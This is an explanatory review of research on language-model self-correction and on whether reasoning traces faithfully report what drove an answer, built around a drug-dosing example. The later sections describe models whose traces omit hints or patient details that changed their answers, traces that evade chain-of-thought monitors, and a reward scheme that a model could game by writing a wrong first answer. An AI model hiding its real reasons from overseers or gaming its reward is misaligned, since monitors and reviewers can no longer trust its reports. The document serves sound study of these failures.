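When a checker flags the dosing chain, the obvious next step is to have the model try again, which may correct its answer from 2.25 ml to 11.25 ml. But checkers also flag sound chains, and some systems revise every answer, even when nothing looks wrong. In those cases, the model may replace a correct answer of 11.25 ml with 2.25 ml. Much of the research on this problem concerns intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model revises its answer without new outside information.

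### Four outcomes and one equation

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and then revises all of them.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 570 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 140 | 260 |

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, here 140 ÷ 400 = 35%. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong, here 30 ÷ 600 = 5%. Only these two outcomes affect accuracy, so, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it,

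change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *R* − *a* × *H*,

where *a* is the initial accuracy, *R* the recovery rate and *H* the harm rate. In this example the change is 0.40 × 0.35 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.11, a gain of 11 percentage points.

Now suppose a better model starts at 95% and has the same two rates. The change is 0.05 × 0.35 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.03, a loss of 3 points. This model has few errors to recover and many right answers to spoil. Revision breaks even when

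*a* = *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*) = 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 87.5%.

A model that starts above 87.5% accuracy should not revise its answers unless it can recover more errors or spoil fewer right answers. This requirement gets stricter as models improve. At 99% accuracy and a recovery rate of 35%, revision raises accuracy only if it spoils fewer than about 1 in 280 right answers.

The equation gives spoiled and recovered answers equal weight. A wrong dose is just as bad for the child however the model arrived at it, but a hospital may still weigh spoiled answers more heavily, for example because staff look less closely at a dose the system has already reviewed. If a spoiled answer counts λ times as much as a recovered one, the break-even point is *R* ÷ (*R* + λ*H*). With λ = 5, it falls to 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58%.

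Zhang's counts for two Llama models show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B started at 89.3%. Revision corrected 35.0% of its errors but spoiled 5.4% of its right answers, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, revision also corrected 35.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors. It spoiled 19.1% of the model's right answers, but accuracy rose by 25.5 points because the model had started at only 17.4%.

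### Early promise and leaked answers

In 2023, revision seemed an easy way to improve a model without training it. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model turns feedback on one attempt into written notes that it uses in the next.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objection that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and that some of the gains reported earlier had depended on access to the correct answers.

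An experiment like this can leak the correct answers even if no prompt contains them. Suppose a program compares each answer with the answer key and asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong. Correct answers are then never revised, so the harm rate is zero regardless of how many the model would have spoiled. The model that started at 95% would gain 1.75 points instead of losing 3. On a yes-or-no question, the request to revise even reveals the correct answer. A hospital would have no answer key for a new patient, so a gain measured this way is weak evidence of what revision would do there.

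### Tasks that make errors easy to see

Stav and colleagues then asked which tasks suit revision, testing five models without answer keys, tools or human feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the shares of the four outcomes that Stav and colleagues report.

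| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery / harm | HLE accuracy | HLE recovery / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% / 6% | 10% → 13% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% / 0% | 11% → 14% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% / 0.5% | 14% → 20% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% / 0.7% | 17% → 24% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34% → 35% | 16% / 27% |

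On SAT, every model corrected at least half of its errors and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Gemini Pro improved even though it started at 97%, because it spoiled none of its right answers.

Accuracy also rose on HLE for all five models, though the gain was statistically significant for only two. Four of the five changed more than half of their correct answers to wrong ones. Initial accuracy was between 10% and 17%, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and when the models guessed again they got those questions wrong and some others right. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

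Revision had mixed results on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the open-ended questions from 35% to 47%, but on the multiple-choice questions Claude Haiku corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all items and spoiled correct ones on 13.25%. The average gain was larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although language models rated how verifiable each subtask was. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku scored lower after revision, and it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly selecting which clues to change.

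Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first attempt. Revision uses more computation, and they did not test whether spending the same computation on several independent attempts would help as much.

The SAT results suggest that, for the dosing problem, asking the model to work backwards from its volume to the dose would be a better prompt than "check your answer". Working backwards is easy, but it only helps if the model reads the label correctly the second time.

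### Twenty-nine models and a gate

Zhang tested revision more broadly, on 82 combinations of 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can judge if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations.

The wording of the revision request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell with all five, but fell least with a neutral request to double-check. When prompts pushed the models to switch answers, they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. A builder who changes the revision prompt therefore needs to measure again how often the model spoils correct answers and how often it fixes wrong ones.

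Some of the largest gains may have little to do with better reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 17.4% on GSM8K, which is suspiciously low, since an older Llama model of the same size scored 80.7% with an ordinary prompt in another study, discussed below. Zhang marks an answer wrong if the program cannot read it, so part of the 25.5-point gain may come from the second pass fixing the format.

Qwen3-Coder 30B made the largest gain on Corr2Cause, rising from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision. But three other models started at exactly 84.77%, which is what would happen if each gave the same answer to every question. Revision may simply have led Qwen3-Coder to give that answer more often.

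Zhang also tested gates, which are small programs that use the first answer, including its token probabilities and format, to determine whether to run the revision. Zhang trained the gates on questions with known answers and compared them with two simpler policies: keeping every first answer and revising every one.

| Model and benchmark | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
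| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

Only the first gate adds much. It let through 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that spoiled a correct one, while revising everything would have lowered the score by 8.5 points. On GSM8K, Llama does far better with its gate than with its first answers, but nearly all the gain comes from the revision itself. The gate for Qwen3-Coder blocked the whole improvement, whatever its cause. Zhang also had a selector choose among the three policies for each model and benchmark, but its choice did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

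Zhang rightly calls the gate results exploratory. Paired records of first and revised answers survive for only two of the GSM8K runs. Zhang could not confirm that many of the gates were tested on different questions from those used to build them. Three gates supposedly revised every answer, yet their accuracy differs from that of always revising.

A summary can mislead even where the records survive. OLMo 3 7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. But the program had kept the first answer by default in 432 of the 1,319 cases, so the unchanged score doesn't show that every review succeeded. Zhang's study is therefore better evidence that revision outcomes vary widely than that any particular gate works.

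### What reflection inside a trace does

Reasoning models often revise without being asked. Their traces contain a candidate answer, then a phrase such as "wait, let me check", then more work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 such traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model marked each line that contained a candidate answer, and the researchers counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection.

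Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer. In most models, fewer than 2% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation, because a reflection on a right answer should confirm it. The recovery rate is more informative. Kang and colleagues measured something close to it in two smaller models that they had fine-tuned on long traces. When the current candidate was wrong, the next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Their method misses corrections made before any candidate appears. For example, if a model reread the label during step 2, before calculating a volume, the method would not count that as reflection.

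In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, but only by fixing their format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning, with little analysis of why it might have failed.

The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct, cut each trace off after the first wrong answer, and prompted for fuller reflection. The prompt asked for the cause of the error, what would have happened under a different choice, and a change of strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62 answers (69%), though a plain second attempt might have fixed some of them too. Because every answer was already known to be wrong, the experiment didn't measure how often the prompt spoils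 right answers. For a model with 95% initial accuracy and the same recovery rate, the prompt would have to spoil fewer than 3.7% of right answers to improve overall accuracy.

A model can also shift to a different approach partway through its reasoning. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million traces, mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found them in about 6%. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right in 14% of the traces with a shift and 33% of those without one.

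A model may change course because a problem is hard, so this gap doesn't prove that shifts cause errors. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points. They regard such shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning. On crosswords, they found no statistically reliable difference after the same control.

In their other experiment, which at first seems to contradict this, the model answered each question twice, and the second prompt included a remark that it needed to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. This was still intrinsic self-correction, because the remark didn't indicate whether the first answer was right, but the model was prompted to reconsider every question rather than only those where it happened to change course.

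Accuracy rose because the second pass made 50,574 wrong answers right and only 23,500 right answers wrong. Given the initial accuracy, it corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones, so the break-even accuracy is close to 50%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started well below that. With the same rates, a model that started at 66% would lose about 7 percentage points. The gains were larger on questions where the first answer had high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many possible tokens. This supports gating, at least for small models.

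### Training a model to correct itself

One possible explanation for these results is that the models had not learned to correct themselves. Zhang describes two methods from 2025 that teach self-correction through reinforcement learning. SCoRe, by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, trains a model over several turns to improve on its earlier answer. S²R, by Ruotian Ma and colleagues, trains both checking and correction, with rewards for the final result and for the process. A 2026 method by Mu and colleagues makes corrections while the model is still writing. When the next token is uncertain, it adjusts the network's internal state with a correction fitted to the text so far.

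An ordinary reward for a right final answer is the same whether the model kept a right first answer or corrected a wrong one. A model can therefore earn the reward just by improving its first answer. Kang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1. A trainer who wants correction could add a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for spoiling a right one. But the model could then earn the bonus by writing a wrong answer first, so the trainer would also have to reward first-answer accuracy.

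Training a model to copy examples of successful correction does not seem to be enough to make it better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on five sets of traces, in which the share of problems with a corrected mistake ranged from none to all. Neither accuracy nor the chance of fixing a wrong answer improved as that share rose. This result gives some reason to prefer the approach of SCoRe and S²R, which train on the model's own attempts.

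Even a model that seldom spoils correct answers may not gain from revision. In Zhang's other surviving set of GSM8K records, Phi-4-reasoning-plus spoiled 2.5% of its right answers and recovered 27% of its wrong ones, so revision would break even at a starting accuracy of about 91.5%. The model started above that, at 92.5%, and revision recovered 27 answers but spoiled 31. About half of its first traces reached their token limit before finishing, so the model might do better with a higher limit. A buyer of a model trained for self-correction should still ask for both rates and the accuracy at which the developer measured them.

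### Prompts with a fixed structure

A well-designed prompt would take fewer resources than training. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) divides the model's work into three phases taken from the psychologist Ann Brown. During planning, the model identifies the type of problem and the rules it needs before starting on a solution. During monitoring, it tracks each intermediate result and looks for inconsistencies. During evaluation, it compares the answer with the plan. The paper claims a threefold increase in successful self-correction.

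That claim comes from a study in which people compared 580 pairs of traces written by Qwen3 8B. When the model made a mistake, it improved its answer 50.0% of the time with the structured prompt and 16.3% of the time with the other prompts combined. Based on the reported error rates, that is about 12 of 24 mistakes and 7 of 43. The difference is probably real, but with so few cases its size is very uncertain. The mistakes also differed between the two groups, and one set may have been easier to fix. Both percentages are recovery rates, calculated only from wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the prompts spoiled correct ones.

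The accuracy results are less favourable. On GSM8K, the structured prompt lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 80.7% to 69.6% and left Qwen3 8B almost unchanged at 91.7%. On CorrectBench, which tests whether a model can find and fix logical inconsistencies, the structured prompt raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 75.0%. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the extra structure distracts a model not trained in long reasoning. They also report that people found the structured traces more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons. This shows that the traces are plausible, but not that the revisions are right.

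### When the feedback comes from outside

Outside feedback gives the model information its first attempt lacked. A calculator might show that 2.25 ml contains 54 mg, or a pharmacist might point out that 5 ml contains 120 mg. Such feedback can raise the recovery rate, and it can also lower the harm rate because it confirms right answers.

Telling a model only that it failed gives it much less information. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying published ones. Three of the eight also judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it analysed the failure and tried again.

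The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after failed questions got a second attempt. Valid questions were not revised, so revision could not spoil them. When a second attempt also failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Trying again without advice worked about as well as trying again with two of the three kinds of written advice. In one case, o4-mini stated the rule against copying but reproduced a well-known puzzle about lily pads, then chose it again on its second attempt.

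Models can fail to use feedback even when it is exact and complete. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a required word count or words that must appear in certain places. After each draft, the program listed every rule the draft still broke. For example, if a draft had 92 words and needed 100, the model would be told to add eight. Each model could revise up to eight times.

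Average success over three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not fully explain the differences either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B started from the same drafts written by Qwen, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of them and Qwen on 15.8%.

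Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from ten words fewer to twenty words more, its median change in length was zero. In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Clearing the earlier dialogue changed how often they stopped repeating drafts, but did not reliably improve the final result.

Acting on precise feedback is close to a solved problem for the strongest models of 2026 on tasks of this kind. In a dosing system, however, a person or another part of the system must discover that the model misread the label before it can give that feedback. A builder who uses a smaller model should also test whether it responds to feedback at all, because it may return the same answer even when the feedback is good.

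### Choosing between keeping and revising

A system can keep every first answer, revise every answer or revise only those that some signal picks out. A builder can choose between these policies as follows:

1. Fix the model, both prompts, the token limits and the program that reads the answers, since a change to any of them can alter the results.
2. Collect past cases with known answers and run the revision on all of them, including those that the model got right the first time.
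3. Count the four outcomes separately for each type of case, and record unreadable answers so that repairs to the format do not pass for better reasoning.
4. Decide how much worse a spoiled answer is than a missed correction, and calculate the break-even accuracy.
5. Keep all first answers if the initial accuracy is clearly above break-even. Revise all of them if it is clearly below and the gain justifies the extra computation.
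6. Build a gate if some available signal separates wrong answers from right ones. Test it on new cases against both simpler policies.

A gate works by selecting a group of answers with a lower initial accuracy, so the break-even point applies to that group rather than to all the model's answers. For example, the model starts at 95% accuracy overall, but when the checker flags 40 of 50 flawed chains and 95 of 950 sound ones, only 95 of the 135 flagged chains (70%) are sound. The next table applies a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5% to all 1,000 chains and then to the flagged ones only. It assumes that each sound chain gives a right answer and each flawed chain a wrong one, and that the two rates are the same for flagged chains as for the rest.

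| Policy | Recovered | Spoiled | Net result | Net result if spoiled answers count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revise all | 17.5 | 47.5 | −30 | −220 |
| Revise flagged chains | 14 | 4.75 | +9.25 | −9.75 |

If correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a correct one count equally, revising the flagged chains is the best policy. If spoiling counts five times as much, revising helps only when fewer than 58% of the first answers are correct. In the flagged group 70% are correct, so keeping all the first answers is better. The flags are still useful because the hospital can show them to a pharmacist.

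A more cautious reviser could change that choice. On BoolQ, OLMo 3.1 32B recovered only 20.7% of its errors but spoiled just 1.4% of its right answers. At these rates, revising the flagged chains would recover about 8.3 answers and spoil about 1.4. The net gain is smaller than before if recovered and spoiled answers count equally, but it is still about 1.5 if each spoiled answer counts five times. Where a new error is especially harmful, a model that corrects less may be the better choice.

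These calculations need more cases than a builder might expect. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so if its measured recovery rate is 35%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 49%. The builder can add past cases that the model is known to get wrong, as long as they calculate each rate within its own group and measure initial accuracy on an ordinary sample.

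The harm rate also needs to be measured separately for flagged answers. A model may be more likely to abandon a correct answer when its initial confidence was low, and a gate tends to flag low-confidence answers. If the harm rate among flagged answers were 15% instead of 5%, revision would spoil about 14 correct answers and recover 14 wrong ones, leaving no net gain.

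## Reading the reasoning trace as an explanation

After any checking and revision, a pharmacist receives a volume and, usually, the text the model wrote before giving it. She may want to use that text as an explanation: the answer is 11.25 ml because the child needs 270 mg and the syrup contains 24 mg per ml. These steps are correct, but they are unfaithful if the model instead copied 11.25 ml from an old note in the child's record. If the syrup were weaker, that model might repeat the old volume instead of dividing by the new strength on the label.

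### Traces that the answer needs

A tester can start by asking the model for its answer without a trace. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the trace to reach it. If the model can't reach the answer without writing, the answer depends on the trace. A large current model can probably give the dose for the 18 kg child straight away, but it could hardly reconcile thirty prescriptions without writing anything down.

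A reasoning trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needed the trace to get there, because the reasoning had to pass through the text. An error in such a trace can change the answer, so a reader who finds one has probably found something that affected the result. If the model already had its answer, it could have written any plausible explanation for it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning. They add that it can still be faithful, since a model might compute 270 ÷ 24 internally and then write down exactly that calculation.

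*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes models judging sources before they write any reasoning. Four models rated sources with their reasoning mode on and off. How a source described its methods affected how much the models relied on it, but impossible statistics made almost no difference, and turning reasoning on did not correct this. A reader of the traces would see the models deliberate about a source, but the weakness was already present before they began.

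Even a trace that the answer needs may leave something out. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore ask separately whether the model needs the trace to process a particular factor, such as a patient's age. They distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may not need the trace at all.
- **Level 1:** the model needs the trace to reach its answer, but age could still affect the answer separately, for example at the very end.
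- **Level 2:** age can't affect the answer separately from the trace, though it may do no more than tilt many steps that are mainly about something else.
- **Level 3:** the model has to spend several tokens in a row mainly on the patient's age.

Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable about a factor only at level 3, and only if the run of tokens is long enough. Most faithfulness tests have covered level 0.

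### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot read a model's true reasons directly, so they add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their traces did not mention it.

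Swapping a detail already in the prompt works the same way. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

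Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young, who reused their design, describes the procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

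The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this option before, and an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a trace's length is not evidence that it reports what influenced the answer.

Suppose an experimenter adds to each of 100 dosing problems a note in which a senior colleague favours a particular wrong volume. The model never gave that volume before the note was added, but now gives it in 40 cases, and 12 of those 40 traces mention the note. The disclosure rate is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%.

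Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The experimenter can estimate how many by running the problems again without the note. Suppose the model gives the same wrong volume in 8 of them. Bürger and colleagues' formula for the share of answers that chance cannot explain is then

*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) ÷ *p*₁₁ = (0.40 − 0.08) ÷ 0.40 = 0.80,

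where *p*₁₁ is the rate of that answer with the note and *p*₀₁ the rate without it. At least 32 of the 40 changes are due to the note, so the corrected disclosure rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5%. This is an upper limit, because the note may also have influenced some of the other eight. If the model mentions the note only when it relies on it, the true rate is between 30% and 37.5%.

Open-ended questions need a smaller correction for chance matches with the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, then adds hints that suggest a wrong answer. If a model abandons the right answer on a four-option question and picks another at random, it chooses the hinted option one time in three. It is far less likely to match a hinted open-ended answer, such as 2.25 ml, by chance.

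### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Two methods of judging the traces gave different results. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the trace relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

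| Model | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of judge could move Qwen3.5-27B from the middle of the table to the top. For the professor's opinion, the average was 97.3% with a word search and 53.9% with the other method, presumably because the word search also accepts traces that mention the professor without relying on him. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels.

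DeepSeek-R1's 75% disclosure rate is nearly double the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model, which makes them hard to compare across studies. Model size hardly predicted disclosure.

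How often models disclosed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, models disclosed the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A hospital has more reason to worry about hints of the second kind, since patient records are full of earlier answers and senior opinions.

Luo and colleagues found much lower disclosure rates with casual remarks such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". After a correction for chance, Qwen3.5-9B disclosed the remark in 22.5% of cases where it switched its answer, and Gemma-4-12B in 12.0%. All these models are open-weight, and the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too old to show how closed models sold in late 2026 behave.

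### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Hint tests compare the trace with an influence on the answer. Other tests change the trace itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to add a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

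The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed when the researchers cut or corrupted the trace, averaged over all the places where they did so.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
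| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the trace had little effect on the model's answers. On algebra, it changed more than 60% of the answers the model gave without a trace. On the logic task, the trace changed many answers but accuracy rose by only one point, which shows that a model can depend on its trace without benefiting much from it.

Two further tests examined how the trace improves accuracy. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain, so extra computing time alone does not explain the improvement. Having another model paraphrase the trace barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the large model did. A stronger model may therefore give a less informative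 trace on the same problem, because its answer depends less on the trace. These traces averaged only four sentences, so the results may not apply to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

Corruption tests also have a weakness that has grown with such models. If a tester changes 24 mg per ml to 120 in the dosing trace and the model still answers 11.25 ml, the model may have ignored its trace, or it may have read the false step and rejected it. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that a reasoning model often disregards text inserted into its trace, even when the text is the correct solution. The model may also abandon its reasoning and answer at once. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace has no effect.

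A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) identified elements that three models included in over 99% of their responses, then inserted hints against those elements into the reasoning trace. The share of responses with the expected element fell below 15% for the Qwen models. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell to about 26% with extreme hints and 44% with plausible ones. This shows that text in a trace can steer an answer, but not that a particular sentence the model wrote itself steered a particular answer.

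### Finding the steps that matter

A tester can test a single sentence by resampling, without inserting text the model didn't write. The tester runs the model many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it, then compares the final answers. Suppose step 2 of the faulty dosing chain reads "120 mg per ml", and 95 of 100 continuations from just after it end in the wrong volume, 2.25 ml. Only 30 of 100 do when the model starts just before step 2 and has to read the label again. Step 2 therefore raises the chance of the wrong volume by 65 percentage points. If the same test shows that step 1 makes no difference, a reviewer with little time should look at step 2.

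The new sentences come from the model itself, so it is less likely to treat them as someone else's text. But the method needs hundreds of runs, and it can miss the influence of a step that the model repeats. If the model restates the label's strength in step 3, replacing step 2 may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the strength. The tester should then resample both sentences together.

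Someone with access to the model's parameters can instead retrain it to unlearn a single reasoning step. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a method by Tutek and colleagues that does this while limiting other changes to the model. The model then answers without a trace. If the answer changes, the content of that step was part of what produced the original answer. The method works only when the model, before unlearning, gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it can reveal a faithful step even in a trace that the answer did not need.

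### Influences missing from a necessary trace

An early defence of traces was that the failures came from problems too easy to need one. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a trace becomes monitorable once the model needs it. Monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect in the 2025 paper's experiments in that setting.

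Bürger and colleagues looked for counterexamples on hard classification problems, including diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 items of patient data. For each item, they had the model write 1,000 traces with the item included and 1,000 with it deleted. They then repeated the sampling so that the way they selected cases would not bias the scores. They kept only cases in which including the item raised the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points. For level 1, the model also had to have less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace.

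With Qwen3 8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason, although many began with a copy of all the patient's data. A language model judged the traces and agreed with the researchers' labels at least 93% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether these items could have affected the answer separately from the trace. They cut each trace off at 20 points and found the earliest one after which the model's answer no longer changed. They then supplied the missing item at that point and kept everything the model had computed so far. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written trace, by biasing steps that were about something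 else, which puts these cases at level 2.

The influence of sex on a thyroid diagnosis may be medically sound, and these diagnoses were correct. But a clinician could not have learned from the trace that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis, and so could not have judged whether it should have. The mechanism is unknown. The experiments covered four models with at most 31 billion parameters, and a trace could get a perfect score by naming every item as influential.

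### Explanation or early warning

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that such omissions are a reason not to treat a trace as a sufficient explanation. Zaman and Srivastava summarise their position as being that traces help communication and are useful for catching undesired behaviour, but need further verification, including methods that test causes inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls the ability to monitor traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety, but also advises against relying on traces alone. The two papers disagree more about what a trace is for than about the evidence.

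Zaman and Srivastava object to the evidence itself. A trace compresses a large, distributed computation into a line of sentences, so it must leave things out, and an omitted hint shows that it is incomplete but not that the rest is false. They support this by separating two routes from a hint to an answer:

direct effect = *p*(hint, old trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new trace) − *p*(no hint, old trace)

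Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the old trace is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new trace is the one it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hint is a colleague's note favouring 2.25 ml. With the old trace, adding the note raises the probability of that answer from 5% to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. Without the note, replacing the old trace with the new one raises the probability from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. The new trace never mentions the colleague, but it contains the false statement "the syrup has 120 mg per ml". Most of the note's effect came through that false step, which a checker can find without knowing about the note.

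In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments that used a professor's opinion as the hint, traces that did not mention the hint had an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, though its size relative to the direct effect varied. Their judge of whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36%, but their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held when they kept only traces with no hint words.

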